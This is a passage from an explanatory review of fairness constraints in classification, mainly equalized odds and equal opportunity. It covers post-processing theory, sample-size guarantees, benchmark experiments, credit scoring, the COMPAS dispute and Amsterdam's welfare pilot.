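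Even then, equal opportunity is harder to audit than equal approval rates. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests audits that query a model repeatedly and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The equal-opportunity audits were much harder, even though they queried only people with positive outcomes. On the Adult census data, they needed about 2,500 to 3,000 queries on average. Giving the auditor the model's scores as well as its decisions didn't consistently reduce the number. Some audits on other data ended without a verdict. The main difficulty seems to arise when the true gap is close to the tolerance, and the most accurate compliant rule has a gap close to the tolerance.

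### When the score is only approximately right

A lender with limited data also has an imperfect score. The earlier proof that post-processing can produce the best compliant classifier applies when the score is the true probability of repayment, which no lender knows. Hardt and colleagues therefore prove a second result for scores close to that probability.

They measure closeness separately for each combination of group and outcome. Take, for example, the repayers in group 1, and compare the share who score above some threshold under the lender's score with the share who do so under the optimal score. The distance d between the two scores is the largest such difference over all thresholds and all four combinations. If each mistake costs at most 1, the best equalized-odds classifier derived from the lender's score has an expected loss at most

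2√2 × d

above the lowest possible under equalized odds. The same bound holds for equal opportunity. With a distance of 3 points, the excess loss is at most 8.5 points.

In the proof, a distance of d means that each point on a group's ROC curve has a counterpart at most d away horizontally and at most d away vertically. Each group therefore has a reachable point near the best equalized-odds point under the optimal score, and Hardt and colleagues show that some point within 2d of it is reachable in both groups. The remaining factor of √2 converts this distance into a loss.

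If the two kinds of error count equally, the excess is at most d. The lender can combine the higher false positive rate and the lower true positive rate of the two nearby points. Both groups can reach this combination, and neither rate is more than d worse than the optimum. If the combination is worse than chance, a suitable coin flip does at least as well. The total error is a weighted average of the false positive and false negative rates, so it rises by at most d, or 3 points in the example.

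This is reassuring for a lender whose score is good for everyone. But d is the maximum over the four combinations, so a model that is excellent for the majority and poor for a small group has a large d. The lender also can't measure d without the optimal score.

### When correcting a finished classifier fails

Even the most accurate possible classifier can be useless for post-processing. Woodworth and colleagues construct a population in which group membership predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other feature. In a lending version with 1,000 applicants in each group, 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 would repay. The other feature is a credit flag that is correct for 80% of repayers and 80% of defaulters in both groups.

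| | Applicants | Would repay | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, good flag | 740 | 720 | 97% |
| Group 1, bad flag | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| Group 2, good flag | 260 | 80 | 31% |
| Group 2, bad flag | 740 | 20 | 3% |

The most accurate classifier approves all of group 1 and none of group 2, and misclassifies 10% of applicants. As in the earlier flag example, a lender that keeps only these decisions can't derive an informative equalized-odds rule from them, and the best rule it can derive is wrong half the time. But approving everyone with a good flag satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, and is wrong only 20% of the time.

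The contrast can be made as large as one likes. If group membership predicts the outcome correctly 99% of the time and the flag does so 98% of the time, the flag rule has an error rate of 2%, while the corrected classifier's is still 50%.

Keeping the score solves the problem. The repayment probabilities in the last column still distinguish good flags from bad ones, so the lender can reproduce the flag rule exactly by approving everyone above 80% in group 1 and above 20% in group 2. The yes-or-no decisions are 100 points from the optimal score, the largest possible distance, so the example is consistent with the near-optimality bound. If an approval counts as a score of 100%, every defaulter in group 1 scores above 98%, but none of them has a repayment probability above 98%.

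The loss function the lender uses to train its model affects whether there is a useful score to keep. Expected squared loss is lowest when the model predicts the actual probability. Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is zero once a prediction is on the right side by a sufficient margin, so in this population the ideal score under hinge loss is again just a yes or a no.

Even squared loss isn't enough if the lender restricts the model too much. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues use the same population but allow only linear models with small total weights or a single feature. The best such model uses group membership and drops the flag, so everyone in a group gets the same score and post-processing can't help. Lenders often impose restrictions like these to keep a model simple or avoid overfitting, and could unknowingly discard the feature they need to comply.

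### Training with the constraint and then correcting

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a lender should take equalized odds into account during training. Their method splits the data into two halves:

1. On the first half, the lender picks the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose sample gap is below a small limit.
2. On the second half, it post-processes that classifier with coin flips to reduce the gap further.

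The second step is necessary because the first compares many classifiers on the same data. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% in a large group and 65% in a small one, and the sample contains 50 repayers from the small group. The classifier has about a 1.6% chance of approving at least 40 of the 50, which would hide the gap. If the lender considers 1,000 classifiers like this, about 16 of them will appear to treat the small group at least as well as the large one. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the gap left after the first step can grow with the number of classifiers the lender considers.

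The second step sets only four numbers, the probabilities of approval for each combination of group and original decision, so it is much less likely to fit the data by chance. If the first step leaves a true gap of ε, removing it completely adds at most ε to the error, by the same argument about taking the worse of each pair of rates.

To get within κ of the error of the best exactly fair classifier in the family, with a gap of at most ε, the method needs a sample of the order of

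(V/κ² + 1/ε²)/P_min.

V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of decisions the family can produce. It affects only the accuracy term. Keeping a learned classifier's gap below ε takes the same order of data as testing a classifier for a gap of ε.

The first step is computationally intractable for almost any interesting family of models because it minimises the number of mistakes directly. Replacing the count of mistakes with a smoother loss, the usual remedy, doesn't work here. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, Woodworth and colleagues prove that nearly matching the hinge loss of the best linear model whose decisions satisfy equalized odds takes exponential time in the worst case, even with a tolerance of almost 12.5 points. Their proof takes a learning problem already known to be hard and adds a second group, built so that equal error rates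 force accurate predictions in the first group.

The worst-case result explains why practical methods settle for approximations, though real lending data may not be this difficult. Woodworth and colleagues suggest constraining only the correlations between score, group and outcome. This constraint is a single linear equation, so it is easy to impose on a linear model. It is equivalent to equalized odds when the model is linear and the features, group and outcome jointly follow a bell-curve distribution. A yes-or-no outcome doesn't follow that distribution, so meeting the constraint doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

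### Estimating the best possible trade-off

A lender with a compliant classifier may want to know how much lower its error could be. Sharma, Koç and colleagues, in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest possible error at each tolerance without training a fair model. They need only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome.

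The method counts an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying as 0.7 of a repayer. Suppose four applicants in a group have chances of 90%, 70%, 40% and 20%, and the threshold is 50%. The lender approves the first two, who count as 1.6 of the 2.2 expected repayers, so the estimated true positive rate is 73%. The expected number of mistakes is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, so the estimated error rate is 25%. Sharma and colleagues use one part of the data to estimate the optimal thresholds for a given penalty λ on the gap, and the rest to estimate the error and the gap at those thresholds. Repeating this for different values of λ traces the curve.

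Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true values under three main assumptions. The probabilities must be correct, they must vary continuously without bunching at particular values, and the lender must be free to use group membership. The data required increases with λ, so the part of the curve near exact equality is the hardest to estimate. The proofs treat each λ as fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses the next λ from the results so far. Sharma and colleagues point out that a fixed grid of values would avoid this problem. The method covers equal opportunity and equal approval rates but not equalized odds.

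They tested it on three kinds of data:

- Simulated data, for which they could calculate the true probabilities.
- CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs that many people have labelled. The share of people who chose a label served as the probability, and one way of sorting the pictures, such as animals against artefacts, stood in for the sensitive group.
- The Adult census data, with probabilities from a logistic regression.

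For equal opportunity, the estimated curve lay below the error of every method they compared it with and varied least across five runs. They suggest that developers use a method's distance from this curve to judge how much the method could improve.

The evidence is strongest for the simulated data. On the census data, the curve is only as accurate as the probabilities from the logistic regression. If a model assigns a 90% chance to people whose true chance is 70%, the method counts a 10% error where the real one is 30%. An overconfident model would therefore also produce a curve below all the others, so the curve's low position doesn't show that it is the true limit. Sharma and colleagues note that no standard fairness dataset includes probabilities, so they had to adapt a collection of photographs.

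### Keeping a tolerance with high probability

If a lender sets its thresholds so that the sample gap equals the tolerance, the population gap will exceed the tolerance about half the time. To be reasonably sure of complying, the lender has to aim for a smaller sample gap.

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, show how a lender can choose a threshold for each of two groups so that the true gap between them exceeds the tolerance ε with probability at most δ. The lender takes a trained score and a fresh sample, and ranks the repayers in each group. If it sets a group's threshold at the k-th lowest of n repayers' scores, the share of all repayers in that group who fall below the threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, provided the scores are continuous. The lender can therefore calculate the probability that the true gap exceeds ε for every pair of thresholds.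 It discards the pairs for which this probability is above δ and chooses the most accurate of the rest.

For equal opportunity, the method needs at least log(δ/2)/log(1 − ε) repayers in each group, which is 72 when ε and δ are both 5%. Equalized odds needs 86 people in every combination of group and outcome. These minimums are much smaller than the numbers in the audit table, but meeting them guarantees very little. With 72 repayers in each group, the only pair of thresholds sure to qualify is the highest repayer's score in each group, and a lender that used it would refuse almost everyone.

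A useful rule needs more data. If the lender wants a true positive rate of about 80%, a normal approximation gives the following limits for a 5-point tolerance and a δ of 5%.

| Repayers in each group | Largest sample gap the lender can allow |
|---|---|
| 490 | 0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 10,000 | 4.1 points |

With fewer than about 490 repayers in each group, no pair of thresholds near 80% qualifies, even if the sample rates are equal. At about 490, uncertainty takes up the whole tolerance, so the lender has to aim for exactly equal rates. In the earlier example with evenly spread chances of repaying, its accuracy would be 0.6 points lower than that of a lender that knew the population.

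Li and colleagues compared their method with FairBayes, which estimates the optimal thresholds from the sample without allowing for sampling error. On simulated data with 1,000 people and a tolerance of 8 points, FairBayes had an average gap of 11.7 points, and its gap exceeded 26.5 points in 5% of runs. Their method had an average gap of 2.8 points, and its gap exceeded 7.3 points in 5% of runs, but it was less accurate (62.1% against 66.3%). On the Adult data, with a tolerance of 7 points, the average gap was 10.7 points for FairBayes and 3.4 points for their method, and accuracy was almost the same (84.7% for FairBayes and 84.5% for their method).

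Equalized odds was harder to satisfy without losing accuracy. On the Adult data, the method was 84.5% accurate with a 10-point tolerance but only 51.2% accurate with a 7-point tolerance, where the gap in true positive rates fell to 0.2 points. This suggests that there was too little data for any useful pair of thresholds to qualify, so the method fell back on rules that gave nearly everyone in both groups the same answer.

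*Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2023) adds a second guarantee that a bank might want, a limit on the share of defaulters it approves. Its simulations show that a method can meet the tolerance on average and still exceed it often. A standard method, which assigns a penalty to each kind of error and to the gap, was tuned to meet a 10-point tolerance. Its average gap was 8.4 points, but it exceeded the tolerance in 33% of runs. The better of the paper's own two methods exceeded it in 5%. That method also refused 49% of the people with positive outcomes, compared with 40% for the standard method, partly because it kept to the limit on approved defaulters much more reliably. FairBayes exceeded the tolerance in fewer than 1% of these runs, so its large violations in the other tests depend on the population and the sample size.

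All these guarantees assume that future applicants come from the same population as the sample. They do not apply if a recession, a new marketing campaign or a branch in a different city changes that population. With a δ of 5%, about one lender in twenty may exceed the tolerance without knowing it.

With plenty of data, the equal-opportunity guarantee can add very few errors. Fan and colleagues used records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, with men and women as the groups and a 5-point tolerance. An ordinary random forest never exceeded the tolerance, but it approved 63% of defaulters. Limiting that share to 10% raised the average gap between men and women from 1.6 to 5.0 points, and the classifier then exceeded the tolerance in nearly half of the runs. Adding the guarantee reduced this to 5.5% of runs. The classifier refused 70% of reliable payers with or without the guarantee, compared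 with 6% for the ordinary forest, so nearly all of the increase in refusals came from the limit on approving defaulters.

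## Experiments on benchmark data

Post-processing a score is nearly optimal if the score is close to the true probability of repayment, but Woodworth and colleagues built populations in which post-processing fails badly. The proofs don't show which case real data resemble. To find out, researchers have trained many models on public datasets and measured their accuracy and error-rate gaps on people who were not in the training data.

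### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

Since 2016, hundreds of papers have proposed methods meant to improve on the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt tested a selection of these methods on five prediction tasks from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. The tasks are to predict a person's income, health coverage, employment and commuting time, and whether they have moved house. Each dataset covers 0.6 to 2.3 million people in four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and Other). They repeated the experiments with only the White and Black groups. They also used a medical survey with 49,075 records, where the task is to predict whether someone uses medical services at least ten times a year.

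They started from four ordinary kinds of model: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They then paired these with five fairness methods:

- Learned fair representations and the correlation remover change the data before training, to weaken the link between the features and the group.
- Exponentiated gradient and grid search retrain a model many times with different weights on the groups' errors.
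- FairGBM builds the constraint into gradient boosting.

Some methods work only with certain models, which left 20 workable pairings, counting the four unmodified models. Cruz and Hardt trained each pairing with 50 random choices of settings, giving 1,000 models per dataset and 11,000 in total: 5,000 with four racial groups, 5,000 with two, and 1,000 on the medical data.

### Unprocessing

Earlier comparisons were often unfair to post-processing. Suppose an ordinary model, post-processed to a gap of exactly zero, is correct 77% of the time, while a fairness method is correct 78% of the time but leaves a gap of 5 percentage points. The extra point of accuracy could come from a better way of satisfying the constraint, but it could also come from the looser tolerance or a better underlying score.

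To separate these explanations, Cruz and Hardt reverse the effect of the constraint, a step they call unprocessing. They keep the fairness-trained model's scores but choose new thresholds for each group to maximise accuracy, ignoring the gap. If the fairness method then reaches 80% accuracy and the ordinary model reaches 81% without a constraint, the ordinary model has better scores. They can then post-process the ordinary model to a gap of 5 points and compare it with the fairness method at the same tolerance.

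After unprocessing, the models trained with exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had about the same accuracy and gaps as ordinary models on the income data. This suggests that training with the constraint mostly shifted the groups' scores relative to each other, which a lender can do just as well after training by moving the thresholds.

### One model for every tolerance

For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt selected the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of its gap. They post-processed this model to tolerances from zero upwards, in steps of one percentage point, using the relaxed linear programme described earlier. They chose the thresholds on one part of the data and measured accuracy and gaps on another.

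On every dataset, the post-processed versions of this single model matched or beat all the other models at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals. Without a constraint, the selected models had an accuracy of 71.3% for commuting time, 77.0% for moving house, 80.8% for health coverage and 83.1% for employment.

For commuting time, moving house and employment, the selected model still came from a fairness method, which had produced a slightly better score. Cruz and Hardt suggest that exponentiated gradient may do well because it averages many models. But exponentiated gradient and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long to train as gradient boosting alone, whereas solving the linear programme usually takes seconds.

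The result fits the near-optimality theorem of Hardt and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt think that gradient boosting on large tabular datasets probably gives scores close to the true probabilities, so the counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues don't arise. The evidence is weaker for small datasets. On the medical survey, post-processing also matched or beat every other method, but the confidence intervals were wide.

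Some of the tasks were also too easy to test fairness methods well. With only White and Black people in the data, the most accurate model had a gap below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point on two. The income task was harder, and the largest gap between any two of the four groups was nearly 40 points. A benchmark with two groups can therefore make equalized odds look much easier to satisfy than it is.

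Post-processing also benefits in this comparison from information that a lender may be unable to get or use. It uses each person's group membership to make decisions, which the law may forbid. It also needs the true outcomes for a representative sample of people. The census survey records an income for everyone in the dataset, but a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved. If the recorded outcomes are biased, the held-out data contain the same bias, so the test can't detect it.

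### What a 5-point tolerance costs

Jiang and Dobriban report accuracy and the gaps between groups at stated tolerances, including for several criteria at once. For each rate, their method requires every group's value to be close to a central value.

Predictive parity doesn't fit this approach directly because precision is a ratio. Jiang and Dobriban therefore fix a central precision, find the best compliant rates for it, and repeat this for 1,000 possible values. If the central precision is 60% and the tolerance is 5 points, every group's precision must be between 57.5% and 62.5%. The true positive rate must then be between 3.2 and 3.9 times the false positive rate in a group with a base rate of 30%, and between 1.4 and 1.7 times in a group with a base rate of 50%. These conditions are linear, so the lender can solve a linear programme for each central precision.

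Jiang and Dobriban tested the method on COMPAS, with Black and white defendants as the groups, and on census income data, once with men and women and once with five racial groups. The table gives averages over 50 random splits, with the standard deviation after each gap. All tolerances are 5 points. The rows for equalized odds alone use the method from *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, which they included for comparison.

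| Data and criteria | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no constraint | 68% | 27 ± 5 | 19 ± 5 | 7 ± 4 |
| COMPAS, equalized odds | 67% | 9 ± 4 | 4 ± 3 | 14 ± 3 |
| COMPAS, all criteria | 61% | 3 ± 2 | 5 ± 3 | 7 ± 4 |
| Income by sex, no constraint | 79% | 14 ± 2 | 8 ± 3 | 5 ± 1 |
| Income by sex, equalized odds | 78% | 3 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 10 ± 1 |
| Income by sex, all criteria | 75% | 5 ± 0 | 2 ± 0 | 5 ± 0 |
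| Income by race, no constraint | 79% | 24 ± 2 | 9 ± 2 | 23 ± 2 |
| Income by race, equalized odds | 78% | 6 ± 2 | 6 ± 1 | 33 ± 1 |
| Income by race, all criteria | 69% | 5 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 7 ± 3 |

"All criteria" means equalized odds, predictive parity and equal approval rates.

Approximate equalized odds alone lowered accuracy by about one point in each case. It also widened the gap in precision, as Chouldechova's formula implies when base rates differ. Adding the other two criteria lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 9 points. It also widened the gap in the share of refused people who had a positive outcome, which none of the three criteria limits. This gap rose from 8 points with no constraint to 23 with all three, measured between the racial groups that were furthest apart.

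The gaps on held-out data depend heavily on sample size. The COMPAS data cover 5,278 people, and the methods set their thresholds on about 1,850 of them, an average of about 460 for each combination of group and outcome. With so few people, the method for equalized odds left an average gap of 9 percentage points in the true positive rate, although the target was at most 5. The income data cover about 1.7 million people, and the same method kept the gaps between men and women in both the true and false positive rates at about 3 points.

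Jiang and Dobriban count a tolerance as met if the average gap is no more than two standard deviations above it. This test is lenient, especially for methods whose results vary widely. One older method passes it on COMPAS with an average gap of 5 points in the true positive rate, a standard deviation of 16 points, and an accuracy of only 50%. A lender that has to comply every time would want to know how often the gap exceeded the tolerance.

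To check how much accuracy they lost because of limited data, Jiang and Dobriban calculated the best compliant rates from the test data, which no lender could do in practice. Under all the criteria, these rates would have given an accuracy of 62% on COMPAS, 75% on income by sex and 69% on income by race. Their method came within about one percentage point of these figures, so nearly all the loss came from the criteria rather than limited data.

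They report that the method randomly changed only 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 2% to 3% on the income data. These figures are measured against a rule that already uses new thresholds for each group, so they leave out everyone whose decision changed because a threshold moved.

### When no rule meets the requested tolerances

A lender can always satisfy equalized odds by approving everyone, but there may be no decision rule based on its score that satisfies a combination of criteria. In that case, Jiang and Dobriban's method multiplies all the tolerances by the same factor and looks for the smallest factor that allows some rule to satisfy all the criteria.

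Suppose a lender asks for tolerances of 10 points on three criteria, and its unconstrained model has gaps of 25, 23 and 8 points. The unconstrained model meets the tolerances if they are multiplied by 2.5, so the smallest factor that works is between 1 and 2.5. The method tests the midpoint, 1.75, keeps the half of the range that must contain the answer, and repeats until the range is narrower than 0.01. This works because loosening the tolerances never excludes a decision rule that was already allowed.

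Jiang and Dobriban found these gaps on the income data with five racial groups, when they required equal opportunity, predictive parity and an equal share of positive outcomes among the people refused. The method had to loosen the tolerances in 66% of runs, on average from 10 to 10.4 points. It loosened them in 10% of runs on COMPAS and never on the income data when the groups were men and women.

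Although the tolerances changed only slightly, accuracy with five racial groups fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 9 percentage points to 57. The classifier roughly satisfied equal opportunity but was much further from equalized odds than the unconstrained model. With men and women as the groups, the best compliant rates gave the same accuracy as the unconstrained model, 79%.

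Using the same factor for every criterion is also a strong assumption, since a lender might prefer to loosen predictive parity a lot and leave equal opportunity unchanged. Jiang and Dobriban leave that choice to the application.

### Images and less accurate scores

Photographs may be a harder test of post-processing than tables, because the scores could be further from the true probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, compared group-blind methods on three tabular datasets and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. All but one of the tasks had at least four possible answers.

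Equalized odds requires groups to match in how often people of each true class receive each answer. The number of separate rates that must match rises from two with two classes to 12 with four. Zhang and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, so the rates of two equal-sized groups can differ by up to twice the stated tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues developed one method for training and one for post-processing. The training method sets different penalties for different mistakes, depending on the person's group, and adjusts the penalties after each round according to the remaining gap. The post-processing method estimates which group a person probably belongs to and adjusts the model's probabilities accordingly. They report that both generally gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than other methods of the same type. They evaluated the two types separately, so the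 results don't show whether post-processing methods outperform training methods on images.

On two of the tabular datasets, they also trained with the constraint until the gap fell to a chosen level, then post-processed the result. This combination usually performed between the two methods used alone. Woodworth and colleagues recommend such a combination partly to remove gaps that, by chance, don't show up in the training data, but this experiment doesn't measure that benefit separately.

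Privacy protection may also make scores inaccurate. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares fairness methods for models trained on synthetic records generated under differential privacy. Post-processing was the most reliable approach. The equalized-odds method of Hardt and colleagues consistently reduced disparities, and its behaviour was stable across privacy levels. The calibrated version from Pleiss and colleagues varied the most. These results extend the support for post-processing to models trained without real records, though only on tabular data.

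In *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) apply privacy protection during training instead. Private training normally limits each person's influence on the model and adds noise. A gap in error rates is harder to handle because it depends on totals for whole groups and can't be split into a separate contribution from each person. Yaghini and colleagues count the model's predictions within each subgroup, add noise to the counts, and use them to calculate the gaps. The user can set the largest allowed gap directly.

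Yaghini and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier private methods on four standard datasets, and strong results with a neural network on CelebA. This is consistent with Agarwal's proof that a private algorithm can't guarantee a bounded gap and also beat a constant answer, because the proof concerns a guarantee for every population, while this method is only designed to aim for the chosen gap.

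### When base rates change

Most of these experiments split one dataset at random, so the test data come from the same population as the training data. The medical survey is a partial exception, because Cruz and Hardt tested their models on a later panel of respondents. A lender's future applicants may differ much more from its past ones.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a fixed rule that satisfies equalized odds still does so if only the base rates change. If the features of repayers keep the same distribution within each group, and so do the features of defaulters, the rule approves the same share of repayers and the same share of defaulters in each group as before. These shares are its true and false positive rates, so any gap in them between the groups also stays the same.

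A rule with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% approves 38% of a group whose base rate is 30%, with a precision of 63%. If the base rate falls to 20% and the error rates stay the same, the rule approves 32% of the group and its precision falls to 50%. A lender that had relied on equal approval rates or equal precision across groups would have to adjust its rule.

On simulated data, Asiaee and Aryan found that the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 3 points however much the base rates changed, while the gap in approval rates grew from almost zero to more than 20 points. When they reset the thresholds to equalise approval rates in a related test, the equalized-odds gap rose from 3 points to about 15. They changed the base rates while keeping the distribution of features the same within each group and outcome. The experiment therefore confirms the mathematics but doesn't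 show how often real changes in base rates meet this condition.

A recession could easily stop a lending rule from satisfying equalized odds. Suppose the group has 300 repayers and 700 defaulters, and a third of the people who would have repaid lose their jobs and default, regardless of what is in their files. The base rate again falls from 30% to 20%. The true positive rate stays at 80%, but 80 of the 100 new defaulters have loans, so the false positive rate rises from 20% to 27.5%. If the other group is unaffected, the rule still satisfies equal opportunity but now has a gap of 7.5 points under equalized odds. The base rate falls by the same amount in both examples, so the lender can't tell from the base rate alone whether its rule still complies.

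The guarantee also applies only if the lender keeps the same rule. Under the theorem's conditions, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying before the base rate fell has a 47% chance afterwards. A lender that updates its scores but keeps a threshold of one half would now refuse this applicant, and its true positive rate in the group would fall. The lender has to either keep an outdated rule that still complies or recalculate its thresholds to satisfy the constraint again.

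Equalized odds can also protect a lender's overall performance when the mix of groups changes. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) considers changes in each group's share of the people with a given outcome. If two groups have true positive rates of 80% and 60%, and the second group's share of repayers grows from 20% to 50%, the overall true positive rate falls from 76% to 70%. If the groups' rates are equal, the overall rate stays the same. This protection, too, depends on the features keeping the same distribution within each group and outcome.

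An auditor who can't predict how the population will change can look for the worst case. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the largest disparity in any population within a chosen distance of the sample. One experiment trained 10,000 classifiers, each on its own sample of 1,000 people from a home-equity loan dataset. The worst-case disparity was usually larger than the disparity in the full dataset, so an audit based on the worst case would leave a margin of safety. The margin depends on the chosen distance, and an auditor can't tell from a sample taken before a recession how large that distance should be.

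## Evidence from lending, courts and public services

Lenders, courts and welfare offices usually learn the outcome for only some of the people they assess, and the law limits which rules they can use. Their data show how large the differences between groups are in practice, but few of these institutions have tried to equalise error rates and published the results.

### Credit scores

Hardt and colleagues applied their criteria to 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. Anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months counted as a defaulter. A score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, corresponded to a default rate of 18%, so they considered a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default. Such a lender might earn $18 on each good loan and lose $82 on each bad one, so approving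 a defaulter would cost about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

They calculated the most profitable rule under each of four constraints:

| Constraint | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates (demographic parity) | 69.8% |

Lenders profit most when they set a separate profit-maximising threshold for each group. A single threshold for all groups earns almost as much, but it makes loans much harder to get for Black people who would not default than for white or Asian people who would not default.

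The gap between equal opportunity and equalized odds comes from the groups' ROC curves. The score predicts default best for white people, who are the majority, so their curve is the highest. Under equal opportunity, the lender pays for extra defaults in the groups with lower curves but can still use its better predictions for white people. Under equalized odds, it must give up that advantage too. Lending also becomes more cautious, so repayers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan, which is an example of levelling down with real scores.

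Hardt and colleagues calculated all these figures retrospectively from published score distributions and default rates, and no lender used the rules. They counted default on any account, which is much more common than default on a new loan (about 2% for people at the cutoff, by their estimate), because a higher default rate shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how the rules rank than of how much a bank would lose. They also look large beside the one-point loss of accuracy under approximate equalized odds in Jiang and Dobriban's experiments, but those experiments allowed a 5-point tolerance and counted both kinds of error equally.

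### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their new arrests over the following two years. It treats scores of 5 or more as "higher risk". The percentages below are calculated from its published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
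|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision (share of higher-risk defendants rearrested) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica charged that COMPAS erred in opposite directions for Black and white defendants. Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk, while white defendants who were rearrested were much more likely than their Black counterparts to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the test was unbiased because it classified Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who use the scores, and that the test looks very different to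 people wrongly labelled as future criminals.

Northpointe and ProPublica both described the same table accurately. Northpointe based its argument on roughly equal precision and ProPublica based its argument on unequal error rates, and these two patterns generally occur together with these base rates.

The base rates of reoffending in ProPublica's COMPAS data are too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces this to a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset. ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But precision, the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, would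 fall from 61% to about 52% with the corrected base rate and the same error rates.

The gap in error rates also has a different source from the gap in the credit data. ProPublica found that the score ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. It put 62.5% of pairs of white defendants in the right order, and 62.3% of pairs of Black defendants. But white defendants' scores clustered at the low end and Black defendants' scores were spread evenly across the scale, so a single cutoff produced different error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) treats it as a misconception that a higher false positive rate for Black defendants must come from less predictive features. Equalized odds should encourage collecting better data about Black defendants, but that remedy might have done little to close this gap.

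### What equal error rates would have required

ProPublica's counts determine the most accurate equalized-odds rule that uses only race and the two risk labels. The rule relabels a random 15% of the higher-risk Black defendants (about 316 people) as low risk and a random 19% of the low-risk white defendants (about 311 people) as higher risk. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 38% and a true positive rate of 62%. The overall error rate rises from 34.9% to 38.4%.

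Among defendants who were not rearrested, about 117 Black defendants would lose the higher-risk label and about 221 white defendants would gain it. A court seems unlikely to assign these labels at random.

A court that used the full scores could set different thresholds instead. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies pretrial detention rules that require only equal false positive rates. This requirement is the counterpart of equal opportunity because not reoffending is the good outcome here.

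"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" measures the benefit of a rule as the number of violent crimes it prevents minus c for each person it detains, where c is the harm of detaining one person relative to the harm of one violent crime. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, c is 0.25. Detaining someone is then worthwhile only if their chance of committing a violent crime is above 25%, whatever their race, so the best rule without a fairness constraint has one threshold for everyone. If false positive rates must be equal, the best rule has a separate threshold for each race, as it does under equal opportunity. For example, a court might detain white defendants if they score above 4 and Black defendants only if they score above 6.

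On the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that equalizing false positive rates would lead to 7% more violent crime than the unconstrained rule, and that 14% of the people detained would be low risk. In these data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. The estimate depends on treating rearrests as a fair measure of crime and, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out longer-term effects of detention.

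They object to race-specific thresholds because two defendants with the same risk would be treated differently. ProPublica objects to a single threshold because innocent people in one group are misclassified more often. The data show how large the drawbacks of each choice are, but both objections are about fairness, so a better estimate of crime would not settle which matters more.

Equalising a tool's error rates doesn't guarantee equal error rates in the final decisions, because a judge usually also sees the defendant's race. Morgan and Pass (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, prove that a rational decision-maker can then gain by treating the groups differently, unless base rates are nearly equal or prediction is perfect. In the relabelled COMPAS data, a higher-risk label would imply a 63% chance of rearrest for a Black defendant and a 51% chance for a white one.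 A judge who detained people only when that chance was above 55% would detain Black defendants with the higher-risk label but no white defendants, so the false positive rate would be 38% for Black defendants and zero for white ones.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam is one of the few places to have tried a correction in live use and let outsiders examine the results. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed results that the city produced for it. The model used 15 features, none of which recorded gender, nationality or ethnic background.

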